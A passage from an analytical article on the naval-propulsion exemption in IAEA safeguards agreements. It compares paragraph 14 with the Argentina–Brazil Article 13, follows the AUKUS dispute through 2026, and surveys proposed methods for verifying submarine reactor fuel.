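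|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Non-application of safeguards | Special procedures | Mostly name |
| Uses covered | Any nuclear activity that does not require safeguards | Propulsion or operation of any vehicle, "including submarines and prototypes"; other permitted uses only if the agency agrees | Substance |
| Notice | State to IAEA | State to IAEA, through ABACC | Channel |
| Earlier promises | Must not conflict with a peaceful-use promise under IAEA safeguards | Must not conflict with a promise in an earlier agreement with the IAEA | Little |
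| Explosives | Not while safeguards are off | Not while the special procedures apply | Name |
| How long | While the material is "in such an activity" | While the material is "used for" propulsion or another agreed activity | Possibly substance |
| Return to normal | On return to a peaceful nuclear activity | On return to any nuclear activity outside the listed uses | Substance |
| Reports | Quantity, composition, exports | The same | None |
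| Contents of the arrangement | "Such matters as, inter alia," timing, procedure and reporting | "Such matters as" timing, procedure and reporting | Small |
| Secrecy | No approval or classified knowledge of "the military activity" | No approval or classified knowledge of "such activity" | Name |

The list of uses in Article 13 is the clearest real change from paragraph 14, and it makes the exemption harder to claim for some reactors and easier for others. A government could in principle claim paragraph 14 for an army reactor, but under Article 13 Argentina would need the agency's consent for that or any other use besides propulsion. Article 13 also names prototypes, so a reactor on land that tests a submarine's machinery can qualify. Under paragraph 14, a state would have to argue that a reactor that will never go to sea is a military activity. The difference matters to Brazil, which has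 been building such a prototype.

The change in Article 1 closes the direct military route that Canada had considered, because safeguards in Argentina and Brazil cover all nuclear material, whatever its purpose. The only way to get different treatment is through an arrangement under Article 13. Rockwood stresses that Brazil cannot declare material or buildings off limits simply because they are connected with submarines.

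Article 13's wording on duration may also give inspectors a firmer case than paragraph 14, under which they depend on the drafters' unwritten agreement that storing and transporting fuel are not military activities. Article 13 applies only while the material is "used for" propulsion, which is difficult to say of fuel in a warehouse. Enriching uranium for a submarine is not propulsion either. A Brazilian lawyer could answer that the article begins with a state's intention to use material for propulsion, and that making the fuel is part of carrying out that intention. But the sentence on duration, which is narrower than the opening, determines when the procedures end.

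The text is slightly less favourable to inspectors in two places. It leaves out "inter alia", on which Carlson's case for extra verification partly rests, but keeps "such matters as", so the list is still arguably open. Its clause on earlier promises refers only to agreements with the IAEA. Rockwood explains that the two states wanted to make clear that the clause did not cover promises made directly to a foreign supplier, though she finds its practical effect similar to that of paragraph 14.

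It is harder to say whether "special procedures" are anything more than the absence of safeguards. Article 1 extends safeguards to everything, so Article 13 can be read as replacing one kind of safeguards with another, which would give the agency a reason to expect some checks throughout. The rest of Article 13 gives this reading little support, because the agency is still not allowed to learn anything classified or to concern itself with how the state uses the material. The change of title let Argentina and Brazil say that nothing had left safeguards, but it did not give inspectors anything more to inspect.

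Silva (2023), who teaches at Brazil's Naval War College, argues in *Safeguards and the Nuclear-Powered Submarines of the NNWS* that the rules contain no gap, only procedures that nobody has drawn up yet, because a state has to negotiate an arrangement and cannot simply declare its fuel exempt. That is correct, and critics who write as if a state could exempt its own fuel are wrong. But the more serious complaint is about the limits that sub-paragraph (c) sets on what the state and the agency may negotiate. Silva sets Australia's Article 14 beside paragraph 14 to show that they match, but leaves the text of (c) out of both columns.

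### What the word "peaceful" can carry

The IAEA never accepted that submarines are peaceful. Article 13 avoids the question by using the term "nuclear activity" wherever paragraph 14 has "peaceful", "non-peaceful" or "military". Only the treaty between Argentina and Brazil describes submarines as peaceful. The distinction became more important when Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The IAEA then confirmed with both states that their existing agreement met the NPT's requirements, and Article 13 stayed in force.

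The Guadalajara definition would work against Argentina and Brazil, the states that wrote it, if it were applied to the NPT. Article III.1 requires safeguards in all peaceful nuclear activities, so if a submarine reactor is peaceful, the treaty requires safeguards on its fuel. Rockwood notes that suppliers would be affected too. If propulsion is peaceful, the nuclear-weapon states may export naval fuel only under safeguards, and should insist that a buyer declare the import and negotiate its withdrawal from safeguards. Argentina and Brazil can avoid this problem by arguing that their special procedures are themselves a kind of safeguards, which gives the new title some legal value after all.

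The definition also does not help with uranium that a country has promised to keep out of military use. Article 23 of the agreement with the IAEA preserves older promises not to further "any military purpose", and an attack submarine serves a military purpose however its engine is classified. Australia's sales agreements avoid this argument by defining naval propulsion as military. A "peaceful uses only" rule is much easier to stretch than one that lists forbidden uses, because the user can dispute what "peaceful" means without openly breaking the promise.

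Canada did not claim that its submarines were peaceful. Early withdrawal would have extended the military stage back to include enrichment and manufacture, without changing the definitions or the wording of the rule. Other governments would also have found this harder to notice than the Guadalajara clause, which they could read and object to because the two countries had published their treaty. An arrangement under paragraph 14 might stay between one state and the Secretariat unless the Secretariat follows Eklund's letter and takes it to the Board. Rockwood suggests splitting such an arrangement into a paper for the Board and a confidential supplement, to protect what the state regards as secret. The Board could then judge an early withdrawal only if the paper it received included the point of withdrawal.

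## The dispute over AUKUS, 2021–2026

When Australia wrote to the IAEA about paragraph 14 in 1978, it was a uranium seller worried about what its customers might do. On 15 September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a defence pact under which the two nuclear-weapon states would help Australia acquire nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. Australia would then be buying submarine fuel itself.

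### Boats, fuel and promises

Australia, Britain and the United States gave themselves 18 months to work out how to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, according to Grossi's report of November 2024 to the IAEA Board, and announced a plan in March 2023. They explained it in New York on 1 May 2025, in speeches collected in the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna's *Combined Statements of the Australia, the US, and the UK on AUKUS* (2025). Australia plans to acquire three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, with an option to seek two more. A new class, the SSN-AUKUS, will be based on a British design. Britain expects its first in the late 2030s, and Australia expects to complete its first in the early 2040s. Australia wants eight nuclear-powered submarines in all, to replace six diesel ones.

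The fuel comes sealed inside the reactors, so the first weapons-grade uranium would reach Australia with the first Virginia boat, and Australia needs an Article 14 arrangement by then. The date may slip. In November 2026 an independent inquiry, whose commissioners included a former minister and a former chief of the Australian armed forces, urged the government to abandon the submarine deal and called its delivery schedules "most likely" unachievable, according to Xinhua's *Inquiry urges Australian gov’t to terminate AUKUS pact* (2026).

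Vanessa Wood, Australia's ambassador for arms control, promised that Australia would not enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or manufacture fuel for the submarines. Britain and the United States will deliver the fuel in complete, welded power units that never need refuelling. Using the fuel in a weapon would require further chemical processing, in plants that Australia does not have and says it will not seek. Corinne Kitsell, the British ambassador to the IAEA, added that opening a unit would be complex and highly visible and would disable the submarine.

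Under these promises, Australia would not enrich uranium, which is the part of a naval programme that would help a bomb-maker most. But another country would already have enriched the fuel, so Australia would hold uranium that needs no further enrichment for a bomb. A French-style LEU core would give inspectors more time to notice a diversion, although Australia would then have to refuel its boats.

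The promises became binding on 17 January 2025, when the three governments' Agreement for Cooperation Related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion entered into force. Britain and the United States may not transfer any nuclear material under it until Australia and the IAEA have an Article 14 arrangement in place. Paul Watzlavick, the American official who presented the agreement in New York, said all three partners must also agree that the arrangement meets "the highest non-proliferation standard", by which they mean that the IAEA can meet its technical objectives throughout the life of the submarines.

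Australia has given up by treaty the option of bypassing paragraph 14, which puts the IAEA in a better position than it had with Canada in the late 1980s. Canada could hint that its navy might receive fuel directly from another navy and bypass the paragraph, and the Secretariat offered it easier terms partly for that reason. However, the treaty binds only three states, and they could amend it. It also leaves open whether a buyer without such an agreement could claim that paragraph 14 did not apply.

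Critics have objected to two other provisions, one of which obliges the partners to keep classified reactor information from everyone, including the IAEA. The agreement also requires Britain and the United States to ensure that Australia gives the agency the "other information and access" that its safeguards obligations require. Paragraph 14 requires a state to report the quantity and composition of its unsafeguarded fuel, and Rauf said in 2023 that both figures were still highly classified for British and American submarines. If the partners treat those figures as classified reactor information, Australia will face the same contradiction that Canada did. Otherwise, someone will have to declassify them or share them with the agency in confidence.

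The other provision, Article VII.E, led to claims that the partners could substitute their own checks for the IAEA's. Watzlavick called this disinformation. Civil nuclear agreements commonly contain the same clause, which keeps safeguards going in all circumstances. That is a fair answer, but in civil trade the clause is there in case ordinary safeguards fail, which is unlikely. With submarines, ordinary safeguards are supposed to pause, so it was reasonable to ask what would apply during the pause.

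### What the partners and China argue

The partners' case starts from the existing rules. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not reactors in warships, and it sets no limit on the enrichment of material transferred between its members. The committee that wrote the model safeguards agreement expected some states to want naval reactors and included paragraph 14 for them, so a state that uses it is following the procedure. Kitsell said that calling the clause a "loophole" was often a deliberate attempt to mislead.

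The partners also regard confidential talks with the Secretariat as a right of every IAEA member. A state under safeguards gives inspectors details of its plants that it would not show its neighbours. If a hostile government could force Australia's negotiations into open debate, it could do the same to other states. The partners add that the Board will not be bypassed, because Director General Grossi has promised to send it the finished arrangement.

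China made its case at the Board and at a series of workshops in Vienna. It published summaries of the 2023 and 2025 discussions through the IAEA, as *Communication dated 1 June 2023 received from the Permanent Mission* (2023) and *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025). The summaries report the views of the speakers, some of whom disagreed with China.

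China's argument starts from the fact that no nuclear-weapon state has ever given submarine reactors fuelled with weapons-grade uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the NPT. The Soviet Union leased a nuclear submarine to India, but India was outside the treaty. Nobody has used paragraph 14 either, and neither the clause nor any later decision defines its main terms. The first arrangement will in practice decide what the clause means for everyone, so China wants all IAEA members to settle that meaning together before Australia and the Secretariat do so in private.

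The amount of uranium adds to the concern, but estimates vary because the size of each reactor core is secret. Rauf uses a figure of about 200 kg per submarine. Guo Xiaobing, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, assumed 500 kg for each of eight submarines and divided the total of four tonnes by 25 kg, the "significant quantity" for one bomb, to get 160 bombs. The 25 kg counts only U-235, so at Guo's assumed enrichment of 93.5% the result should be about 150. With Rauf's figure it would be about 60.

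Anton Khlopkov, who directs a research centre in Moscow and was speaking personally, raised different worries. He said LEU fuel would remove several of the risks. He also asked the partners to explain how AUKUS is connected to the 1958 defence agreement between Britain and the United States, which their documents mention repeatedly and which also covers the exchange of information on nuclear weapons. Some people fear that Australia's submarines could one day carry such weapons. The 2025 agreement reaffirms Australia's promise never to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, but that promise does not settle whether the submarines' launch tubes could physically hold one.

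Rauf wants to close the gap altogether. At the 2025 workshop he suggested that IAEA members study whether to delete or amend paragraph 14 and its counterpart in the agreement of Argentina and Brazil, so that ordinary safeguards would apply again. After open consultations among members, the Board set a partial precedent in 2005 by revising the small quantities protocol, a standard text that suspends most inspection procedures in countries with very little nuclear material. But revising a standard text does not change agreements already in force. The IAEA counts 183 non-nuclear-weapon states with agreements based on the model. Each would have to accept the change, and those that want submarines would have the least reason to do so.

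Rockwood and Mayhew take the exemption as given. Rockwood told the 2023 workshop that naval propulsion and the supply of HEU are both lawful, and that people should stop arguing about this and turn to harder questions, such as how to bring inspection as close as possible to the reactor. At the 2025 workshop, Mayhew focused on what inspectors must achieve and did not discuss legality. In Mayhew's account, the general aims of safeguards stay the same when a state uses paragraph 14. Inspectors must still be able to detect diversion of declared material, misuse of declared plants and any undeclared nuclear activity.

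### May a nuclear-weapon state supply the fuel?

The partners have the better argument on the text of the NPT. Article I restricts only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, and a submarine core is neither. But the partners overstate the history when they say that the drafters of the NPT foresaw naval propulsion. The records support this claim for the committee that wrote the model agreement in 1970–71, but the evidence about the diplomats who negotiated the treaty itself is mostly recollection. Rockwood said flatly that the negotiators debated the issue and decided against a ban, and Rauf asked for documents that prove it. The partners' legal argument does not depend on those documents, because a treaty member may do what the treaty does not forbid.

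The AUKUS partners' argument about enrichment is weaker than it sounds. At a side event in Geneva in July 2024, they pointed out that the United States, the Soviet Union, Russia and China had all supplied HEU reactor fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states. Rauf agreed, but replied that every one of those transfers took place under safeguards. The research reactor transfers therefore show that the NPT has no enrichment limit, but they are not a precedent for removing uranium from routine inspection for decades, which is what alarms China.

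The arrangement should also be stricter for more highly enriched fuel, even if enrichment is irrelevant to whether the transfer is lawful. If an inspector loses track of an LEU core, the material still has to be enriched further before it can be used in a weapon, and somebody might notice the plant doing it. Losing track of a core of weapons-grade uranium is much worse because that material needs no further enrichment.

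Guo also argued that the IAEA would breach its own Statute, which forbids it to let its assistance further a military purpose. Ionut Suseanu, a lawyer on the agency's staff, answered at the 2025 workshop that assistance and safeguards are separate functions. In the early 1980s, the Director General concluded in a study that safeguards agreements allowing non-explosive military uses are consistent with the Statute, and the Board took note of the study. Guo's argument about the Statute is the weakest of the objections to AUKUS, because if it were right, paragraph 14 would have been unlawful from the beginning for every state that signed it.

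Kitsell's promise that the arrangement "will not remove nuclear material from IAEA oversight" also needs careful reading, because the clause is titled "Non-application of safeguards". The promise is consistent with that title only if "oversight" means something other than safeguards. The agency may learn a core's weight before it enters service and measure it again afterwards, but the ordinary inspection rules stop in between. Rauf's statement that the fuel will not be under safeguards is true of the time in service. Nobody outside the talks can yet judge how much the checks before and after service will make up for the lack of safeguards during it.

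The law on imported naval fuel has become clearer. In 2017 Rockwood argued with some caution that such fuel falls under safeguards on arrival and needs an arrangement to leave them. In 2023 she called the text unambiguous. She also cited a 1993 case in which North Korea tried to keep inspectors away from two sites because they were military. The IAEA replied that a military connection gave no automatic exclusion, and its Board agreed. Suseanu took the same view of naval fuel, whether a state makes it or imports it. Australia and its suppliers also accept the need for an arrangement, so they and China now agree that fuel cannot pass from one navy to another without involving the IAEA.

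### Who approves the arrangement?

The committee that drafted paragraph 14 deleted a requirement that the Board approve each arrangement, and Eklund told Australia in 1978 that arrangements would go to the Board for "appropriate action". The partners now rely on that phrase. Rauf's slides for the 2023 workshop quote more of the correspondence. Australia had written that an arrangement "would be referred to the Board" and would require the Board's approval, and Eklund answered that "the understanding of the Australian authorities is correct". Australia's position was therefore stricter when it was a seller than the vaguer one it holds now as a buyer.

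The IAEA also changed its language. The 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* stated that the Secretariat would submit any such arrangement to the Board "for prior approval". In the 2022 edition, published after AUKUS began, the arrangement "will be reported" to the Board. According to Rauf, the agency's legal office said it had never reviewed the older edition. Participants at the 2025 workshop stressed that the glossary has no legal force. The change may simply have corrected a mistake, since the committee had deleted the approval requirement. But the timing invited suspicion, and Khlopkov was right that the agency should have publicly explained its reasons.

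Grossi holds that questions about the meaning of paragraph 14 are a matter for the state and the Secretariat. Each safeguards agreement lets the state and the agency consult about interpretation, and lets the state put a question to the Board. No clause gives that right to a third government. China replies that "the Agency" in paragraph 14 means the whole organisation, including its members and Board, not only its staff. Suseanu's own presentation partly supports this, because the Statute gives the Board authority to carry out the agency's functions. The Board could tell Grossi to explain the terms of paragraph 14, or set up a committee to study them, without waiting for Australia to ask. It has discussed AUKUS since 2021 without doing either, and Rauf blames the Board for this as much as the Secretariat.

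Much of the disagreement is about whether Australia's arrangement is a model text or an application of one. IAEA members have always negotiated model safeguards texts together, and Rauf lists examples from 1959 onwards. The Secretariat then applies those texts to each country in private. The partners see Australia's arrangement as an application. Khlopkov sees it as closer to a model, because the confidential annexes that the Secretariat negotiates with each state follow existing templates, and there is no template for a submarine. Wood denied that Australia wants to create a model for others, but the first arrangement will serve as one anyway, because the next applicant will ask for the same terms.

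That suggests dividing the work. Members could discuss what "military activity" means, or when naval fuel should come back under safeguards, without seeing any Australian drawings. The agency must keep what it learns about a particular state confidential, but it may give the Board specific information to the extent that the agency's work requires. Rauf's proposal for a general technical report from the Director General would respect both limits. The partners have rejected any intergovernmental talks outside normal Board discussion, arguing that these would politicise the subject. They have some reason to worry, since Rockwood recalled that one earlier safeguards committee was "wildly unsuccessful" and thought it better to leave new technical problems to experts when the politics are tense. Some participants at China's own workshop said the same.

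The difference between approving Australia's arrangement and receiving a report on it matters only if the Board dislikes the arrangement. According to Rauf, the Board approves some documents and takes note of others, and taking note counts as assent, so a satisfied Board could accept the arrangement either way. If the Board were unhappy, a power to approve would let a majority stop the arrangement, while a right to receive a report might only let the Board object. Khlopkov wants the Board to decide by consensus, which he says has been the custom for new safeguards concepts. That would give every member, including China, a veto over a use of nuclear material that the NPT allows.

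A hostile Board vote would not automatically stop the fuel transfer. As Watzlavick described the 2025 agreement, its conditions are that Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA and that the partners are satisfied with it. The Statute provides a more practical restraint by putting the Director General under the Board's control. A Director General who completed an arrangement against the wishes of a clear majority would be defying that authority.

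### Changing the names

Rockwood ended her 2023 talk with a test for any arrangement: "if the names of the parties involved are changed, is it still acceptable?" Some people argue that Australia's good record should earn it more flexible terms. Rockwood answered that other states will inevitably cite the result as a precedent, so the terms have to work for any state.

The partners accept that their arrangement should be judged on its merits, but they resist uniform rules. Naval programmes differ, and in 2024 Australia doubted that a single approach could meet the IAEA's objectives in all of them. This is compatible with Rockwood's test, provided that the terms depend on facts and not on reputations. Another country with welded foreign reactors, no enrichment plant and an additional protocol (the voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for secret work) should get Australia's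 terms even if its government is widely distrusted, and a country that enriches its own fuel should face more checks even if it is widely trusted.

The IAEA already has a method that makes this distinction. Its staff map the routes by which a state could technically obtain material for a bomb and plan inspections to cover them. As Mayhew points out in a set of slides, the method by definition excludes judgements about whether the state intends to take any of these routes. If staff applied it honestly, inspection plans would vary with states' fuel cycles, but states in the same factual circumstances would get the same plan.

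The hard cases are terms that seem tolerable only because the state is Australia. Suppose Australia could declare the weight of a reactor core without any independent check, because British and American secrecy rules forbid measurement. Few diplomats expect Australia to lie. Many would object if Russia sold Iran a sealed reactor on the same conditions, which would show that they had been relying on trust. Such a term would fail the test and should be replaced, or at least matched by a stronger check elsewhere.

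China proposes clear and uniform rules for all members, now and in the future, which Rockwood also wants. But its agenda item at the Board names only AUKUS, although Brazil has been discussing naval fuel with the Secretariat since 2022. If China's concern is the meaning of paragraph 14, a general item would serve better. China could reply that Brazil makes its own LEU fuel and receives no weapons-grade uranium. That difference is a good reason for stricter checks on Australia, but it does not explain why only Australia's case should need agreement from all members.

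### Grossi's reports

Grossi reported to the Board on Australia's programme in September 2022, mid-2023, November 2024 and November 2025. According to China's ambassador, quoted in The Statesman, the AUKUS partners proposed an amendment on their submarine cooperation to a safeguards resolution at the IAEA's General Conference in September 2022, then withdrew it after China objected. The ambassador described the amendment as an attempt to make the deal legitimate.

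In March 2023, two months before formal talks on the arrangement began, Grossi said in Washington that inspectors would want to check a submarine "before it goes in the water and when it comes back". Grossi added that if the agency could not put together a watertight system, "we would never agree". That statement is stronger than anything in paragraph 14. Grossi can still refuse terms that leave the agency unable to do its job, and the 2025 agreement between the partners makes such a refusal effective.

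The 2024 report confirmed that Australia had kept the Secretariat informed and met its reporting duties. Inspectors had collected environmental samples and visited a naval base that will maintain the submarines. That year Australians helped repair an American Virginia-class submarine at HMAS Stirling, a base in Western Australia, but worked only on its non-nuclear parts.

By the fourth report the talks had reached the design of future buildings. The partners told the Board in November 2025 that the talks covered the area for which the agency will keep accounts, the layout of the new facility and site, and "safeguards by design", which means planning for inspection before construction starts. They gave much the same list four months later in *Any Other Business (AUKUS Partners’ Trilateral Update)* (2026), published by the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna. The mission also announced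 that the Geelong Treaty, a bilateral treaty with Britain on the SSN-AUKUS, had entered into force in December 2025. The treaty requires all work under it to follow the 2025 agreement and Australia's safeguards obligations.

The partners often cite these reports as proof that the programme is sound. The reports show that Australia has reported what it must, but it has no naval fuel yet, so its clean record is little evidence of what will happen in the decades when ordinary safeguards will not apply. Rauf complained in 2023 that the Secretariat's reporting gave no specifics on how it would safeguard a submarine. The published lists of subjects have since become more precise, but the proposed checks remain confidential.

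### The Review Conference and the Board in 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they could in principle use those meetings to settle their position on naval reactors. The draft final document of the 2022 conference included a mild paragraph on the subject. According to Rauf's slides, it noted that the topic interested the treaty's members and that states pursuing naval propulsion should engage openly with the IAEA. The conference ended without adopting the document.

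Rauf wanted a committee of the next conference to examine the technical side of the exemption. The partners held a side event in New York on 8 May 2026 and published a working paper, according to their statement to the IAEA Board, *Any other business (AUKUS partners’ update)* (Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, 2026). The event and the paper both presented the partners' own position. The conference failed that month, so the treaty's members again had no agreed statement on whether or how a non-nuclear-weapon state may use submarine fuel. This slightly favoured the partners, because the existing text stayed in place and the talks in Vienna could continue.

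The argument then returned to the Board, where China has its own agenda item on the nuclear material that Australia is to receive and the safeguards that should cover it. China's Foreign Ministry said in 2021 that the Board had created the item by consensus, but the AUKUS partners say it has never had consensus support. Both may be referring to the same meeting, since the Board can adopt an agenda without a vote even when some members dislike an item on it. By China's count, the item had appeared 17 times at meetings of the Board and the General Conference by April 2025.

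In June 2026 Australia reported that talks with the IAEA had continued in Australia in March. *Transfer of the nuclear materials in the context of AUKUS* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, records Britain's reply to China on behalf of the partners. Britain denied that anyone was pressing the Secretariat to reach an arrangement and referred doubters to the working paper from the failed conference.

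At the September meeting, Sonia Farrey, speaking for the partners, repeated that the NPT permits transfers at any enrichment level, but added the condition that they must not be for nuclear weapons. She accused China of using the item to promote "a political narrative" and confirmed that British and American submarines would begin rotating through Australia in 2027 (FCDO, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). Those boats will belong to nuclear-weapon states, so their visits do not depend on Australia's arrangement.

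On 18 November the Board considered naval propulsion in Australia, Brazil and South Korea in turn, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026). Grossi had proposed these items, and the partners had long argued that items proposed by the Director General were the right place for the discussion. China also kept its separate item on the agenda, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Сессия Совета управляющих МАГАТЭ начнется в Вене в среду* (2026).

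In a reply during the Australian agenda item, China's ambassador, Li Song, extended the complaint to cooperation between the United States and South Korea. Li said it would be the second case, after AUKUS, of a nuclear-weapon state transferring nuclear material for non-peaceful purposes, and wanted the Board and all members to agree on the safeguards first. American officials answered that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate them, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The European Union welcomed South Korea's reporting and expected any finished arrangement to go to the Board for appropriate action. No country had concluded an Article 14 arrangement at the time of the meeting, as the Korea JoongAng Daily noted in *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

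## How fuel in a submarine reactor could be verified

The checks that Australia is discussing with the IAEA are confidential, so outsiders have to judge them from published proposals. Inspectors would need a way to be sure that no uranium is missing from a reactor they are not allowed to look into, on a vessel whose location is secret for months at a time.

Inspectors at a civil power station use an underwater camera to read the serial numbers on the fuel in the core, and test a random sample of the fresh fuel for gamma rays from U-235, according to *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009). Together with seals and surveillance cameras, these checks let inspectors know where the material is at all times, which *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) calls continuity of knowledge.

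None of this works on a submarine, because there is no open pool for a camera, the navy classifies the fuel's design, and American and British crews never open the core during the boat's life. Paragraph 14 also bars the IAEA from classified knowledge of the military activity.

Philippe published an early model for verifying naval fuel in 2014. It treats the fuel as a separate stockpile. Inspectors record what enters it, the state agrees to a limit on its size, and everything in it must eventually return to the civil accounts. Philippe had Brazil in mind and assumed LEU fuel, separate fuel elements and a hatch above the reactor. Later proposals also follow the fuel stage by stage but differ over how much inspectors need to see.

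### Enrichment and the fuel factory

At an enrichment plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state, the main difficulty is speed rather than secrecy, because ordinary safeguards apply and inspectors can weigh and sample the product, a simple compound. Carlson warns that a state that had prepared in advance could reconfigure a large plant and remove significant quantities of highly enriched uranium within days, or remove low-enriched uranium just as quickly and enrich it further in a secret plant. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, therefore wants Brazil to accept instruments that measure enrichment continuously and to let inspectors check its material accounts every month instead of every year.

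Australia will not enrich uranium, but someone still has to measure its submarine fuel before the supplier seals it into the reactor. Rauf wants IAEA staff to check the quantity and composition of the uranium at the American or British plant, then photograph and mark each reactor unit. Neither supplier has to let them in, because nuclear-weapon states choose which of their plants the agency may inspect.

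Fuel becomes secret at the factory, when it takes its final shape. Philippe would put the secret steps in a "black box", a closed part of the plant that inspectors may enter only when production has stopped and no bare fuel is in view. Inspectors would measure the uranium before it goes in. The finished fuel elements would come out in casks that hide their shape. At the mouth of each cask, an instrument would bombard the element with neutrons and count the neutrons released by fission to determine how much U-235 is inside. Inspectors would then seal the cask. At the end of a production run, the uranium that went in should equal the uranium in the casks plus the scrap and whatever remains in the box.

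Measurement error is the weak point, and it matters more for HEU. Suppose the instrument is off by 1%. Philippe's example of a small LEU core contains 1,125 kg of uranium enriched to 7%, so the error is 0.8 kg of U-235, about a hundredth of a significant quantity. For a 500 kg core enriched to 93%, the error is 4.7 kg, almost a fifth of a significant quantity. Repeated in the same direction across eight such cores, that error could hide 37 kg of U-235, more than enough for one bomb.

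Some navies would object even to a reading of the U-235 content. Carlson points to the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA showed that inspectors could verify nuclear material without learning its secret shape, mass or composition. Instruments for this purpose typically have an information barrier that shows the inspector only whether an item passes. Shea is less confident and warns that secrecy may prevent the IAEA from basing its conclusions on ordinary accounting. Shea recommends that states never classify the total amount of uranium in naval fuel or its enrichment, and that factories process their scrap often enough for inspectors to check most of the material at least once a year.

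Philippe would also limit each state to two cores per reactor, one in the boat and one in reserve. A government that made three cores for its only submarine would have to explain the third, even if all its fuel was accounted for.

### Loading the core

In Philippe's model, fuel and inspectors enter the naval base through a single entrance that leads straight to the fuel store, so that inspectors see nothing else. A mobile workshop covers the submarine's hatch in dry dock. Inspectors leave while the crew opens the reactor, return to watch the casks come and go, and put seals on the hatch when the work is finished.

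Reddie and Goldblum (2018), in *All hands on deck*, argue that such proposals underestimate how hard it is to get inspectors into a naval base, where almost everything is sensitive. They recommend concentrating on the stages where the risk of diversion is high and there is little to hide, and starting with a minimal protocol that nuclear-armed states might also sign. This advice suits enrichment, but it does not help with a finished core of weapons-grade uranium, where both the risk and the secrecy are high. Their doubts about access are somewhat weaker for Australia, where according to Rauf inspectors already visit HMAS Stirling. But no Australian reactor is there yet, so inspectors have yet to make their hardest requests for access.

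Australia will not load fuel, and Carlson compares its sealed reactors to batteries. The shipyard builds the hull over the reactor without a refuelling hatch, so anyone who wanted the fuel would have to cut the submarine open and spend several months rebuilding it. Carlson concludes that inspectors need only confirm that nobody has removed fuel. If the agency needs figures for its books, the United States could declare nominal ones, which nobody would have to verify.

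Rauf, by contrast, wants an independent measurement before the supplier closes the reactor. Carlson's argument holds while the submarine is in service, because no fuel can be added or removed while the reactor stays closed. But without a measurement, only the supplier and the buyer would know what the reactor contained at the start. The risk is small with Australia, since a supplier that wanted to give an ally bomb material could do so without a submarine. Later buyers and suppliers may be less trusted, and they could ask for the same terms.

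### On patrol

A typical patrol lasts 70 to 90 days, according to Carlson. The IAEA usually aims to detect a diversion within one month for fresh HEU, three months for used HEU and a year for LEU. A submarine running on LEU therefore returns to port well within the year. One running on used HEU returns just within three months, so inspectors would have to see it after every patrol to meet the goal. A submarine with a new HEU core would exceed the one-month limit on its first long voyage, although the fuel becomes highly radioactive once the reactor has been running.

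In port, inspectors could first check that they are looking at the right boat. Carlson notes that a state might show them a substitute, so painted numbers are not enough. Inspectors could then check the seals. Rauf suggests doing this at least once a year in Australia. For Brazil, whose boats will have a hatch, Rauf suggests every quarter and whenever a port call lasts more than seven days. Rauf also suggests examining the hull with ultrasound or X-rays to show whether anyone has cut and rewelded it.

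When a seal breaks on a submarine, perhaps because of corrosion or an emergency repair, inspectors cannot remeasure the fuel as they would in a warehouse, because they cannot reach it. They need other evidence that the core is still there.

Shea proposes two such signs. An inspector could hold a neutron detector near the reactor while the captain raises and lowers the power on request. The IAEA already checks research reactors this way. The boat would have to be away from other nuclear submarines, whose reactors could interfere with the reading. Alternatively, the crew could keep small tabs of titanium or hafnium in a sealed container beside the reactor. Neutrons make these metals slightly radioactive, so a laboratory could later tell that the reactor had produced significant power.

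Both methods show that the reactor runs but not how much uranium it contains. Tabs can also reveal too much, since a precise reading would tell inspectors how hard the submarine had been working. Shea suggests visits when the reactor first starts and at one-third and two-thirds of the way through the core's life. For a 33-year core, that means one visit every eleven years. Such visits might reassure other governments that the submarine is nuclear-powered, but they are far too infrequent to detect a theft in time.

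*Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (Cogswell and Huber, 2021) proposes a check that does not require anyone to board the submarine. Used fuel emits antineutrinos, particles that pass through steel and water almost unhindered, so a navy cannot block them. Some fission products, including cerium-144 and ruthenium-106, keep producing them for a year or more after the reactor shuts down. Cogswell and Huber calculate that a detector of about 100 kg could confirm between patrols that nobody had removed the core, and that one of about ten tonnes could tell whether its enrichment had changed. The larger detector would counter a tactic that Carlson describes, in which a state replaces an HEU core with an LEU one and keeps operating the submarine.

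These are calculations, and a detector on a quay would have to work despite background radiation and a suspicious navy. The IAEA has also been slow to adopt such equipment. According to *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors*, large civil reactors do not use ordinary power monitors because they proved intrusive, costly and hard to maintain, with little benefit over seals and cameras. The case for new instruments is stronger on a submarine, where cameras cannot watch the fuel and a broken seal is hard to follow up.

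### Removal and storage

In Philippe's model, inspectors confirm that the hatch seals are intact before the crew removes any fuel. The crew moves each element under water into a shielded cask, which the inspectors then seal. They record the pattern of radiation from a random selection of casks so that a later comparison can show whether anyone has disturbed the contents. A gamma detector on a pole then shows whether any used fuel remains in the reactor vessel, without anyone looking inside. In dry storage, thermal cameras can monitor the heat from each cask.

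All of this shows that nobody has touched a cask since it was sealed, but not how much uranium it contains. As *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) explains, radiation from fission products drowns out the radiation from uranium and plutonium, so outside measurements of used fuel cannot directly show what is left.

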